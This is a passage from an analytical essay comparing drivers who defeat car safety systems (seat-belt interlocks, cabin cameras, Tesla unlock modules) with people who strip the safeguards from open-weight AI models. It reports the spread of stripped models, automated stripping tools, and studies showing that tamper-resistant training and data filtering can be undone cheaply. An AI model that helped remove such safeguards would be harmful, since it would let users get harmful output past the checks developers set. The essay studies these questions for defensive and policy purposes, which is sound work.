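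### Does refusal still stop casual users?

Even if refusals do little against a determined attacker, they might stop someone who asks a harmful question on impulse and gives up when refused. Neither of OpenAI's documents measures this. A good study would count how many people look for a workaround after a refusal.

The driving research offers a weak reason for optimism. A check that is easy to beat can still influence people who aren't trying very hard to beat it. Autopilot's force check was crude and easy to satisfy, but it did affect ordinary behavior. Mueller and colleagues found that drivers had no hands on the wheel 48% of the time before first-stage reminders, 40% during them, and 35% in the ten seconds or so afterward. Ten of the 14 drivers never got locked out.

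A refusal has one advantage over the reminder, in that a user who accepts the refusal goes without the answer, at least from that model. A driver can satisfy the reminder in a moment and go back to the phone.

The reminder has the advantage of repeating, so a driver who dodges one will get another within a few miles. A person who switches to a stripped model may never see a refusal again, which leaves the safeguard only one real chance to work. Thousands of stripped models are already available for download, so getting past the safeguard may take no more than a search.

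How much this matters depends on the harm. Building a biological weapon takes materials, skill and persistence, and someone who gives up at the first refusal probably wouldn't have managed it. Casual users can do far more damage with harassment, scams or fake sexual images, which take little effort with a model's help. Refusals by the standard copy could prevent a lot of that damage, provided most casual users don't know about the stripped copies or won't bother to get one.

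## Who removes safeguards, why, and how removal spreads

The best data on how many ordinary people will bother to remove a safeguard come from American cars of the 1970s. Evidence on today's drivers is much more limited. AI models with their safeguards removed are easy to count, but little is known about the people who use them.

### The seat-belt interlock of 1974

In August 1973, NHTSA began requiring new cars to have a seat-belt interlock, which stopped the engine from starting until front-seat occupants fastened their belts. Most Americans didn't wear belts at the time. Like driver monitoring, the interlock came with the car and got in the way of people who mostly just wanted to drive.

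Westefeld and Phillips (1975), in *Safety Belt Interlock System*, describe an NHTSA-funded telephone survey of 2,226 drivers of 1974 cars in 19 cities. A third said somebody had disabled the interlock in their car, and another 13% said they left it working but fooled it, some only occasionally. Both count as circumvention here, for a total of 46%. Drivers may not have admitted everything, but they were probably fairly honest, since the belt use they reported closely matched roadside observations.

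Inconvenience and physical discomfort were the most common reasons, each given by 12% of all the drivers interviewed. Another 11% thought belts were unnecessary on short trips. Only 5% objected on principle, and 4% doubted that belts made them safer. About one driver in five also reported that the interlock had malfunctioned, and 9% had a car that wouldn't start even with the belt fastened.

About half of the drivers with a disabled interlock had disabled it themselves. The rest had relied on relatives, mechanics, friends or car dealers. Women were more than twice as likely to say that a family member had done it as to say they had done it themselves.

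Another 23% of drivers hadn't disabled the interlock but wanted to. Nearly nine in ten of them said they had never got around to it, while 5% said it was too complicated and 2% mentioned the law. So these interlocks still worked mainly because drivers had put off disabling them, which they wouldn't do forever. Among people who had owned their car for six months or less, 30% reported a disabled interlock, compared with 40% of those who had owned it for 15 to 18 months.

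Westefeld and Phillips (1976), in *Safety Belt Interlock System Usage Survey*, tracked belt use in the same cities. In February 1974, 64% of people in the front seats of 1974 cars wore both lap and shoulder belts, but by June 1975 only 35% did. In 1973 cars, which had just a warning light and buzzer, the figure was 3%.

That last comparison overstates the interlock's effect, because the 1974 cars also had a new one-piece belt, and many people in older cars wore only the lap belt. If we count everyone who wore at least a lap belt, belt use in June 1975 was still 43% in the 1974 cars, compared with 20% in older cars, even after a large share of drivers had found a way around the interlock.

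Congress ended the experiment anyway. Many drivers resented being forced to buckle up, and some wrote to their representatives. A law enacted on October 27, 1974 barred NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. According to an NHTSA letter to a senator, the agency deleted the interlock requirement two days later. The ban on requiring interlocks is still in force under *Title 49, §30124* of the U.S. Code.

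NHTSA had some warning that this might happen. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) finds only one agency-funded study of the interlock from before the requirement, which compared several belt systems in rental cars. Belt use was not significantly higher with the interlock than with a buzzer and light, and about a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car. Asking drivers in advance showed that removal would be common, though the match with the later figure is partly luck, since drivers with the milder systems gave the same answer.

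### Why drivers do it now

There seems to be no comparable survey on driver monitoring. Press reports, product reviews and small studies show some of the motives but not how common each one is.

Annoyance is the most obvious motive. Some annoyed drivers are paying attention and dislike the interruptions. Others want to do something else, like the doll buyers who wrote about napping or using their phones. The reminders are working properly when they interrupt someone who wants to nap, and a more accurate monitor would only annoy that person more.

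False alarms are a separate problem. In the month-long Tesla study described earlier, about half of the first-stage reminders went to drivers who already had a hand on the wheel. A driver who accepts the need for monitoring could still reasonably conclude that this monitor doesn't work. A more accurate monitor would help in this case because it would give that driver fewer false alarms.

Other owners want a feature that the maker has locked. Electrek attributes much of the European demand for regional unlocks to repeated delays in approving Full Self-Driving. In South Korea, some owners had paid more than $6,000 for the feature on cars built in China, which weren't eligible to use it. These owners may not object to the attention check, which the unlock leaves running. Approval in their country would meet their demand, but not that of a driver who wants to sleep.

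Finally, some drivers want an audience. *Tesla owners are now filming themselves breaking the law on FSD* (Lambert, 2026) describes clips on Instagram, TikTok and X in which owners sleep, play video games, watch television or type on a laptop while the car drives. One man boasted in his caption that he had "beat the eye tracking camera". Lambert, who writes for Electrek, thinks owners used to hide such behavior.

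For a driver like this, the safeguard may be part of the attraction, because beating it makes a better video. We can't tell from the clips how many people behave this way when nobody is filming, and some of the clips could be staged. But everyone who watches them learns that the camera can be beaten, which may matter more than what the person in the video does.

### From one developer to a finished product

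Most people who want to remove a safeguard can't work out how, so the spread of removal depends on what the few who work it out do with their knowledge.

With the interlock, somebody turned that knowledge into a product in about six months. In February 1974, a New Jersey car owner received an advertisement for a $4.98 mail-order device that would override the interlock. The seller pointed out that a bag of groceries on the passenger seat could set off the system, and argued that drivers, not Congress, should decide whether to buckle up. Schneider (1974), in *FMVSS INTERPRETATION*, a reply from NHTSA to the owner's congressman, called such sales "reprehensible" but said the agency had no remedy once the customer had bought the car.

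Regional unlocks for Teslas followed a similar path. According to Electrek, the idea gained attention when a developer showed that a small device could switch on features that Tesla had locked. A "cottage industry" then grew up around similar modules, which sell for about €500. A different developer published unlocking code online, and Loynds (2026), in *South Korea Is Cracking Down On Tesla Users Using This Dangerous Mod*, puts the cost of the hardware it needs at about $20. It isn't clear whether the code or the first modules came earlier. Someone with technical skill can now do for about $20 what other owners pay about €500 for, and those owners are presumably paying largely to avoid having to understand the technology.

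The modules also spread across borders. Tom's Hardware reports that suspects in the Korean police case had imported theirs from Europe and China. There may also be a rental market for unlocked cars. KOCPC, a Taiwanese website, relays a social media post about people in China renting out unlocked Teslas for 100 yuan an hour or 333 yuan a day. One post is weak evidence that many people do this, but renters would be able to drive an unlocked Tesla without owning the car or a module.

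Teslarati's *Tesla hits FSD hackers with surprise move* reports that more than 100,000 owners in China had "reportedly" installed the modules, without saying who counted. Loynds repeats the number as an estimate, also without a source. Neither Tesla nor the Chinese government appears to have confirmed it.

The 100,000 figure has already changed meaning in the retelling. ThreatCluster's *Tesla Disables Unauthorized FSD Access in Over 100,000 Vehicles*, an aggregator's summary of another outlet's story, says Tesla has shut FSD off in 100,000 cars worldwide. Tesla has certainly done this to some owners, but the original figure counted installations in one country. That count includes owners Tesla never caught, so the number of shutoffs could be very different.

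The figure of 100,000 is at least possible. It would be just under 4% of the 2.74 million China-built cars covered by Tesla's August 2026 recall. At €500 each, the modules would have brought in about €50 million, which is a lot for a cottage industry but not absurd. Even if the figure is right, it counts regional unlocks, so we can't infer from it how many drivers have escaped the attention check.

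### Counting stripped models

Most stripped models are on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Each model there normally has its own repository, a public folder containing the weights and a description.

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched the site for words that publishers use to advertise models without safeguards, such as "uncensored". After he excluded everything except text-generating language models, he had 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts as of September 9, 2025, or about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site.

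The search probably caught some models that nobody had stripped, because one of the terms was "roleplay", which a publisher might use for a model that writes fiction and still refuses to help with a crime. The search would also have missed any stripped model whose publisher didn't advertise that it was stripped.

Sokhansanj tested whether the models matched their labels by giving 20 of them, and five unmodified models, 50 unsafe requests each, on subjects such as fraud, disinformation and evading regulations. Nearly all the requests were made without a jailbreak attempt. The modified models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests on average, and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. When the request was for harmful instructions, such as how to write a phishing message, compliance was almost zero among the unmodified models and more than 75% among the modified ones.

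The difference is large, but five originals can't serve as matched controls for 20 modified models, so this isn't a strict before-and-after comparison. The group averages also hide a lot of variation. One unmodified DeepSeek model complied with 39% of the requests, and its stripped version complied with more. The 20 aren't a random sample of the 8,608 either. Sokhansanj chose them to cover the main model families, favoring large and recent models that people can run at home.

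The test also measured willingness rather than skill, so a confident answer that wouldn't work in practice still counted as compliance. Stripping the safeguards had clearly not wrecked the modified models, though, since only about 3% of their responses were blank or nonsensical.

Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, an NPR story from May 2026, reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models whose ability to refuse had been removed by one particular method of editing the weights, up from about 600 in 2024.

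Sokhansanj counted 8,608 models altered by any method, including some that may not have been stripped. Eight months later, NPR counted 6,000 altered by one method. The lower figure therefore doesn't mean that the number of stripped models fell. The two sets also overlap, so the counts shouldn't be added. The tenfold rise is more informative because it covers a single method, although some of it may come from publishers switching to that method from older ones.

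The rise is partly due to automation. The head of an AI security company told NPR that stripping a model used to require a senior data scientist, and that anyone with a $400 laptop can now do it. A free program does the whole job, sometimes within minutes. As with the Tesla unlocks, people can now use a skilled person's method without understanding it.

In Sokhansanj's data, five accounts supplied 60.6% of the downloads, and one of them, apparently run by a single person, accounted for 21.5%. Several of the biggest accounts seem to specialize in converting models into convenient formats, and they offer both ordinary and stripped models. More than half of the repositories contained files in a format designed for consumer hardware. The most common model size was about eight billion weights, and a model that size fits on a mid-range graphics card.

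### Who uses them?

NPR's evidence on who uses stripped models is a handful of anecdotes. Several people on X said they had used them to make pornography. Someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, someone recommended the automatic stripping program to a user who wanted help with scam calls. But security researchers also use stripped models, and a terrorism researcher told NPR that police might use them to simulate attacks.

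We know from these examples that both hobbyists and criminals are interested, but not in what proportions, because extremism monitors and security companies look for dangerous users, and some sell protection against them. A person who writes violent fiction at home doesn't show up in anyone's monitoring. Interest also doesn't necessarily lead to harm. The person in the chat room may have received incorrect information, and may not have been telling the truth.

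Criminals aside, people who remove AI safeguards share some motives with drivers who circumvent monitoring. Ordinary chatbots sometimes refuse innocent requests, which is like a false alarm, and someone who wants pornography wants a function that the developer has locked. The man who wrote the stripping program objects on principle. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that this creates a "stifling intellectual climate". The seller of the 1974 interlock device made much the same complaint about Congress.

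Principle was a minor motive among the drivers in the interlock survey, and it may also be minor among people who download stripped models. It could still matter a great deal if it is common among the few people who build the tools, because everyone else depends on their work. The program's author is already preparing to keep the program available in case hosting sites remove stripped models.

### Repositories, downloads and users

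Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads of the models in his collection, which contains 8,608 repositories. These figures don't count individual users or different models.

One stripped model can appear in many repositories, because people copy it, compress it to different sizes and upload it again. Many of these copies get few downloads. Compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories but only 10.1% of the downloads. A count of repositories therefore mostly measures how active the publishers are.

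A download count measures file transfers, so someone who runs a model on a rented server and starts a fresh server each morning may add a download each time. A person can also download a model once and share it with any number of friends without adding to the count. The figures were missing for 837 of the repositories, and the study didn't cover other websites. One popular ordinary model had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as the whole collection.

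The data don't cover people who use a model through a company that runs it for them instead of downloading it. This gap doesn't seem serious, because Sokhansanj found only one stripped model among the 529 models on a large service of this kind.

The gaps in the car data are in different places:

| Quantity | Cars | Stripped models |
|---|---|---|
| Versions on offer | No good count of devices or forks without monitoring | 8,608 repositories, with duplicates and some false matches |
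| Copies obtained | About 100,000 unlock modules in China, according to the press; no good figure for dolls or devices that suppress reminders | 43.1 million downloads, with repeats |
| People using them | Tesla can detect some unlock devices, but not a convincing doll | Unknown |
| What they do with them | Videos, reviews and police cases | Anecdotes |

The most useful missing number for cars is how many miles people drive with the attention check defeated. Without it, nobody can say how much more dangerous that driving is, even if investigators find a device in every wreck. There is also no good estimate of how many people use AI models with their safeguards removed, or how often they ask for something harmful.

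The 1970s researchers got around a similar problem by watching traffic at intersections and then phoning people. Researchers today can't directly observe people using stripped models, but they could ask a large sample of adults whether they have used one, and why. Some criminals would lie, but hobbyists probably wouldn't, and even a decent estimate of the number of hobbyists would be an improvement.

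### What predicts removal

The strongest evidence concerns the burden on ordinary users, and it comes from an accident of timing. Because Congress changed the law partway through the 1975 model year, carmakers sold similar cars with three different systems within a few months. Some had the full interlock. Others had a light and buzzer that continued until the driver buckled up, and the last had a reminder that stopped after four to eight seconds. Westefeld and Phillips interviewed 3,153 drivers of 1975 cars for their follow-up survey:

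| System in the car when delivered | Drivers who said it had been disabled | Drivers who said they wore a belt |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | 36% | 50% |
| Continuous light and buzzer | 20% | 70% |
| Brief light and buzzer | 4% | 33% |
| No warning system | | 24% |

Drivers disabled the interlock, the most demanding system, most often and mostly left the brief reminder alone, presumably because it was easy to ignore. They disabled the continuous buzzer less often than the interlock, and it produced the highest belt use of all the systems, although another 16% of its drivers admitted to fooling it.

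The comparison has some weaknesses. Only 326 drivers had the continuous buzzer, and those with the interlock had owned their cars three months longer, on average, than those with the brief reminder. When roadside observers checked a smaller group of the same drivers, the order was the same but the gaps in belt use were narrower. Still, the survey gives some reason to think that a stricter safeguard can protect fewer people than a milder one.

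Small design choices can matter too. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* describes a later study of an interlock that kept drivers from putting the car in gear. About 80% of participants found it acceptable, while only 32% favored one that stopped the engine from starting. The gear interlock at first blocked all 16 participants who said they always wore a belt, because they were used to shifting into gear before buckling up. So even people who already do what a safeguard requires may find it a nuisance if it intervenes at the wrong moment.

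For AI models, this suggests that unnecessary refusals create demand for stripped copies. A developer that reduced these refusals would give students, novelists and security researchers less reason to look for a stripped copy. This is a guess from the car evidence, since nobody seems to have tested whether models that refuse more harmless requests get stripped more often. Reducing unnecessary refusals also wouldn't deter anyone who wants the harmful answers.

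More people want to remove a safeguard when it is burdensome, but how many do so also depends on how easily the removal can be copied. The interlock on 1974 cars had to be disabled separately in each car, and many owners who disliked it never got around to it. Fewer people are likely to be held back this way when they can download an AI model with its safeguards already removed.

Users may also strip models less often when the safeguards are harder to remove. Sokhansanj found that models from Microsoft's Phi family made up 3.5% of the stripped repositories before March 2025 and 1.4% afterward, even though Microsoft kept releasing new versions. He suspects that Phi's safeguards are harder to remove. But Phi may instead have become less popular relative to rivals such as Alibaba's Qwen, whose share nearly doubled to 32.1%.

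A visible community can both prompt people to remove a safeguard and help them do it. Someone who has never thought of fooling a cabin camera may see a video of it, and someone who wants a stripped model can ask a forum which tool to use. New stripped models also tended to appear in waves after major open-weight releases, which suggests that some people are ready to start stripping a model as soon as it comes out. It is hard to tell how much these communities increase demand and how much they just bring together people who already wanted the safeguard gone.

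Communities don't always encourage people to remove safeguards. The openpilot and sunnypilot developers can ban weakening driver monitoring without losing most of their users, because most people install a fork for other reasons. They also have a reason to ban it, since a reputation for crashes would hurt the whole project. People who publish stripped models have much less reason to police one another, because their users want models that don't refuse.

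## Making safeguards harder to remove

Tamper resistance is how much effort and skill someone needs to remove a safeguard from a product they have. It differs from prevention in that some people will still succeed. A mechanic could easily disable the 1974 seat-belt interlock, but many owners who wanted to disable it never got around to it.

Removing a safeguard may take money, time or skill, or simply be annoying, and this deters people who don't think the result is worth it. A safeguard can therefore be tamper-resistant for one person and not for another. Making one AI model's safeguards very hard to remove does little good if people can already download an equally capable model with its safeguards removed.

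Carmakers have mostly tried to make the monitor harder to fool, although openpilot also keeps its steering and braking limits in separate safety firmware. Developers of open-weight models can't monitor what runs on users' own computers, so they have to make safeguards harder to remove by changing the weights.

### From the steering wheel to the camera

In *Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), the American Automobile Association (AAA), a federation of motoring clubs, measured how much better cameras monitor drivers than steering-wheel sensors do. Four researchers drove four cars along a California toll road in ten-minute stretches, by day and by night. The Cadillac and the Subaru monitored the driver with an infrared camera, while the Hyundai and the Tesla used steering-wheel sensors.

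In two of the tests, the researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked down until the car alerted them. The camera systems alerted them after about 7 seconds on average, and the steering-wheel systems after about 57. In a third test, the researchers tried to prevent alerts using only their hands, heads and eyes. The average time between alerts rose to 2 minutes 15 seconds with the cameras and 5 minutes 39 seconds with the steering-wheel systems.

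The cameras were about eight times as fast with a driver who simply looked away, but only two and a half times as fast with one who was trying to evade them. Their lead in the share of time drivers were engaged shrank even more, from about 37 percentage points to about seven.

AAA still saw an advantage in the cameras, because evading them took more work and forced the researchers to look at the road now and then. It suggested that the extra effort might deter some drivers from trying, which is plausible, but this test couldn't show it because the researchers' job was to keep trying. The researchers also seem to have improved with practice, and an owner has months to practice. In three of the four cars, they went longer between alerts at night, after the daytime runs, although darkness had made no difference in the other tests.

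Neither camera system shut itself off when a researcher set off dozens of alerts in ten minutes, because the researcher responded promptly to each one. AAA recommended that cars disable the automation for the rest of the drive after too many early alerts. This would catch drivers like those in the month-long Tesla study, who ended nearly all their alerts at the first stage. But a car with a sensor as inaccurate as the one in that study would also disable the automation for many attentive drivers.

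In some tests for the 2024 safeguard ratings, IIHS engineers tried to deceive the monitoring systems by covering the camera lens, obscuring the driver's face, and having the driver hold a foam block about the size of a phone. No system passed every monitoring test. Ford's came closest, alerting immediately when the engineers hid the face or the lens but failing to detect that the driver's hands were busy. Another carmaker's system didn't react to a hidden face or lens at all. A camera therefore adds little tamper resistance unless the software issues an alert when it can't see the driver.

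In every rating category, at least one system did well, so IIHS concluded that the fixes were readily available and expected rapid improvement. IIHS announced no new round of these ratings between late July and early December 2026.

Euro NCAP's current protocol goes further than AAA's test of a single long look away, because it requires monitors to add up short glances. Each improvement has left something open:

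| Improvement | What it bought | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| A camera in place of steering force | Alerts about 50 seconds sooner when a driver looks away | False faces, and glances meant only to stop a warning |
| Infrared light | Monitoring that works in the dark | Some delay when low sun hits the driver's face |
| Adding up short glances | Detection of the pattern seen in the San Antonio crash | A phone held in the same line of sight as the road |
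| Lockout after repeated alerts | A penalty for drivers who answer each alert and look away again | Drivers whom the monitor wrongly rates as attentive |

These improvements affect some drivers much more than others. An absent-minded driver can't comfortably ignore an alert every few seconds, but a driver who wants to sleep can buy a doll's head once and, if it works in that car, do nothing more.

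### Training a model to resist changes

One way to protect an open-weight model is to train it so that later fine-tuning fails to bring back the harmful behavior. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, developed a method called TAR that rehearses the attack in advance:

1. Start with a model that already has an ordinary safeguard, such as refusals.
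2. Simulate an attacker by fine-tuning a temporary version of the model for a short time.
3. Measure how well the safeguard survived in the attacked version.
4. Adjust the original weights so that the safeguard would have survived better.
5. In the same adjustment, penalize any loss of ordinary ability.
6. Repeat with other simulated attacks.

If θ stands for the model's weights, the training looks for the θ that makes this sum as small as possible:

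λ₁ × average of *S*(attack(θ)) + λ₂ × *R*(θ)

Here *S* is a score that is low when the safeguard survives an attack, and the average runs over the simulated attacks. *R* is low when the model handles harmless text as it did before. The two λs set how much each goal counts. Without *R*, the best solution would be to fill the weights with noise, which would make the model safe but useless.

The choice of *S* mattered a great deal. When the researchers rewarded large errors in the attacked version, the model learned to produce huge errors in the first few steps of an attack (each step is a small adjustment of the weights), after which the attacker recovered quickly. This scored well without giving lasting protection, much as a driver can satisfy a monitor without paying attention. Rewarding uncertainty instead of error worked better for dangerous knowledge. The researchers then tried up to 26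 attacks, many of them unlike those used in training, and reported that the safeguards withstood hundreds of steps.

The UK AI Security Institute judged in 2025 that people can undo current tamper-resistant tuning within minutes, using very little data. This doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier result, because a few hundred steps on a small model may take only minutes.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models, five of which had added defenses. For every model, at least one kind of tampering made it far more likely to answer harmful requests while lowering its score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. This is more direct evidence than OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment that a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its ability.

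*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 defenses and sorted them into two strategies. Some try to stop harmful fine-tuning from working. Others let it work but try to make it ruin the model's general ability, leaving the attacker with a useless model. All 15 rely on limited assumptions about the attacker, such as a short simulated attack, and nothing enforces the protection when a real attack goes beyond those assumptions.

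The researchers then tested six of the defenses on four models with seven or eight billion weights, fine-tuning them for longer than the defenses were designed for. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the heaviest training, the defended versions of one model ended up almost exactly as harmful as the undefended version.

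The exceptions were one defense that kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and several other runs in which the model became more harmful only as it became less capable. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that the defenses mostly delay an attacker.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Developers can filter dangerous material out of the pretraining data so that the model never learns it, instead of defending a safeguard added after pretraining. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of this approach, filtered out biology text that could help someone create a biological threat.

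The researchers first had a language model read about 24,000 relevant documents and list the telltale terms. A simple program searched the training data for these terms and let through the roughly 92% of documents that contained fewer than two. A small language model, trained partly on examples labeled by experts, could then read the rest and pick which to remove. This filtering took less than 1% of the computing needed to train the final model. For most of the training data, though, the researchers skipped the small model and removed every document the word search had flagged, including many harmless ones. They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what was left.

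The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on unrelated subjects, and no better than chance on one version of the biology test. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the best safeguards added after pretraining could withstand. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly weakened another safeguard but didn't restore the filtered models' missing knowledge. So filtering also protects against accidental damage by ordinary users.

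The UK AI Security Institute, whose researchers took part in the study, considers training data selection and full-access audits the two most important techniques for managing open-weight models. In a full-access audit, testers can modify the model as an attacker might.

Filtering has limits, however. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still answer questions about the missing biology when given a passage containing the answer. A model with a search tool could find such passages itself, though so could its user. Adding a second safeguard that disrupts the model's handling of dangerous subjects helped with this, but none of the combinations withstood every attack. Teaching the model false biology didn't help, and often raised its score on tests of real biology.

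Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering works best for whole fields of science or engineering and poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. They also note that one attempt at filtering, for gpt-oss, was ineffective. It's unclear how well filtering would work for hacking, where attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. It would probably do little about harassment or scams, which take hardly any specialized knowledge.

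A more precise filter might help. According to *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026), GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some French from scraps quoted in English documents, so removing whole documents can miss a lot unless far too many are removed. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, the words and word fragments that a model reads. They used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge because their models were too small to have dangerous abilities worth testing.

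Rathi and Radford's largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. Filtering whole documents instead reduced the equivalent compute only about 30-fold. Both methods worked better as the models got bigger. These reductions measure how little medicine the models learned, but not how hard it would be to teach them medicine afterward. On that question, Rathi and Radford found their filter ten times as robust as a leading method of removing knowledge after pretraining.

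A safeguard that is ten times as hard to undo may still be easy to undo. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that anyone with the right data and skills could undo the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100 of computing.

Their own experiments used protein language models, which learn patterns in the building blocks of proteins instead of words. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from eight million to three billion weights, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Filtering made the larger models clearly worse at predictions about viral proteins and barely affected the rest. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance, for at most about $80 even in the largest model. The experiments measured general skill with viral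 proteins, so they can't show how much that skill would help someone do harm.

Maiwald and colleagues also describe a related technique that gathers the dangerous knowledge in one removable part of the weights. A developer could publish the model without that part and offer the full version to trusted users. Legitimate biologists would then have access to knowledge that filtering removes for everyone.

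### The dispute over durability tests

*On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) argues that the tests behind durability claims can easily make tamper-resistant safeguards look more durable than they are. Its case studies included TAR. According to a summary by Zloczower and colleagues, repeating the original tests with ordinary variations, even a different random starting point, overturned the conclusions.

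It is hard to show that a safeguard resists removal, partly because surviving one attack does not mean it will survive others. The people who design a defense usually also choose the attacks used to test it, and they may not choose the strongest ones. Casper and colleagues report that designers often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, but independent testers find that the best methods resist only several hundred fine-tuning steps. Hossain and colleagues add that defenses are hard to compare because researchers test them with such different attacks and measures.

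Tests of dangerous knowledge can also mislead. On the standard multiple-choice biology test that O'Brien and colleagues used, always picking the longest answer gets 46% right, when blind guessing should get 25%. They removed the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. Without this step, they could have mistaken test-taking tricks for dangerous knowledge, or missed a real difference.

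This dispute matters because governments and companies may rely on these results when they decide whether to release a model. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* recommends narrower claims about well-defined attackers. Saying that a safeguard "withstood 500 steps of this kind of fine-tuning" is much less impressive than calling it "tamper-resistant", but others can check the claim.

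Safeguards that eventually fail can still be useful. Even this critical paper accepts that durable safeguards could make an attacker's work harder, and a modest amount of extra effort can deter many people. If removing a model's safeguards took a weekend, many people would presumably put it off, as many drivers did with the interlock.

I find the objection stronger as a criticism of the claims than of the safeguards.

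 A delay still has value if people describe it as a delay, and if they know whom it delays.

### How much cost, and for whom?

Having to do almost any work themselves would deter casual users. A driver who evades a camera by glancing at the road has to keep doing so on every trip, so AAA's point about effort is reasonable for cars. Most users of stripped models do almost no work because they use a copy someone else published. The relevant measure is therefore how much effort it takes the most skilled person willing to publish a copy to remove the safeguards.

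Data filtering may hold up better than the effort needed to undo it suggests, because it removes little that most people want. Someone who downloads a stripped model to write violent fiction doesn't need it to know virology. Few hobbyists would bother to restore that knowledge, so a restored copy might never appear on a public site, and anyone who wanted one would have to make it themselves. This is a guess about motives, and a single person could prove it wrong by publishing a restored copy.

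A well-funded group planning a biological attack would have to pay for a laboratory, materials and trained people, so even several thousand dollars of computing to remove a model's safeguards would be a minor expense. A cost barrier is more likely to stop a lone person with little money or technical skill, though that person would also struggle with the laboratory work.

Restoring the lost ability may cost more in larger models. In the protein study, the computing needed to restore performance grew threefold to sixfold as the models went from 650 million to three billion weights, roughly in proportion to size. If that trend continued up to a trillion weights, restoration would cost between $15,000 and $30,000, which would rule out most individuals. But this estimate extrapolates more than 300-fold from small, specialized models, and could easily be off by a factor of ten. The cost would also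 fall over time, because computing keeps getting cheaper and the published weights don't change. And Maiwald and colleagues tested only one way of restoring the ability, so cheaper ones may exist.

AI assistance mainly threatens to reduce the skill a person needs to remove a safeguard. Maiwald and colleagues note that some people currently lack the expertise to fine-tune a language model. A coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software on its own, can do a growing share of that work. Most of the work looks like ordinary engineering, so the agent may have no obvious reason to refuse. None of these studies tested whether a novice with such an agent could undo a safeguard. An experiment could compare novices with and without an agent, using a harmless stand-in such as the medical knowledge in Rathi and Radford's study.

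An agent can't make computing free or supply unpublished data. Maiwald and colleagues see some promise in controlling access to data, because their models needed examples from a family of viruses to predict its proteins well. But most of the relevant protein data is already public.

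## Control after release: open driving software and connected cars

If a safeguard only delays people, it matters what the maker can do once somebody gets past it. Control after release is a maker's power to detect changes to a product that users already have, and to update, restrict or withdraw it. Tesla has a lot of this power over its cars, and the developer of an open-weight model has almost none. comma.ai falls in between, because it can't switch off anyone's copy of openpilot but runs servers that many users presumably want to keep using.

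| Power | Tesla | comma.ai | Developer of an open-weight model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect changes | Reads a car's logs remotely | Can inspect published forks and users who connect to its servers | Can inspect published copies |
| Update | Sends new software to the car | Publishes new versions, which users can ignore | Publishes new models, which users can ignore |
| Restrict | Turns off a feature in a particular car | Bans a fork and its users from its servers | Writes license terms |
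| Withdraw | Can remove a feature permanently | Can stop offering the code | Can stop offering the weights |

comma.ai's position is the most interesting one for AI developers. If rules and useful services can protect a safeguard in software that anyone may change, they might also protect one in weights that anyone may download.

### From a product to public code

comma.ai originally meant to sell its driving system. Its founder, George Hotz, had made his name by breaking Apple's restrictions on the iPhone. In 2016 he planned to sell the comma one, a $999 kit that would steer certain Honda and Acura models and control their speed. California's Department of Motor Vehicles sent him a cease-and-desist letter that January. According to Fortune's *This Self-Driving Car Startup Just Shelved Its Device* (2016), Hotz replied that the state's requirements didn't apply, because a driver would have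 to supervise the system constantly.

On October 27, 2016, NHTSA wrote to Hotz, urging comma.ai to delay selling its device until the company could ensure it was safe. The agency warned that it could prohibit sales if it found the device defective. Hotz had told people that the device wouldn't make a car autonomous, though he advertised it with the slogan "Ghostriding for the masses". TTNews' *NHTSA Scared This Self-Driving Entrepreneur Off the Road* reports that NHTSA thought it very likely that some drivers would use the device for more than its intended purpose.

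The letter came with a special order, a formal demand for information. comma.ai had two weeks to respond or risk a fine of roughly $20,000 a day. *These Are The 15 Questions That Caused George Hotz to Cancel* (Tatarevic, 2016) covers all 15 questions. NHTSA asked on which roads, at what speeds and in what weather the device could operate safely, and what testing supported the answer. It asked what would happen if somebody installed the device in an unsupported car. It also asked how comma.ai would keep users safe, giving automatic shutoff and owner education as examples.

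Hotz canceled the product the next day. He complained on Twitter that NHTSA had opened with threats, and said he would rather build technology than deal with regulators and lawyers. NHTSA's spokesman replied that canceling was Hotz's own decision. Tatarevic thinks comma.ai could have answered the questions in a day. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicle Company Shuts Down in Fear of Regulation* argues that NHTSA wasn't trying to shut the company down, and suggests that Hotz was put off partly by having to sign the answers under oath.

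They seem to be right about the letter, which asked for a delay. But only a company that had done the testing would have found the questions about it easy to answer.

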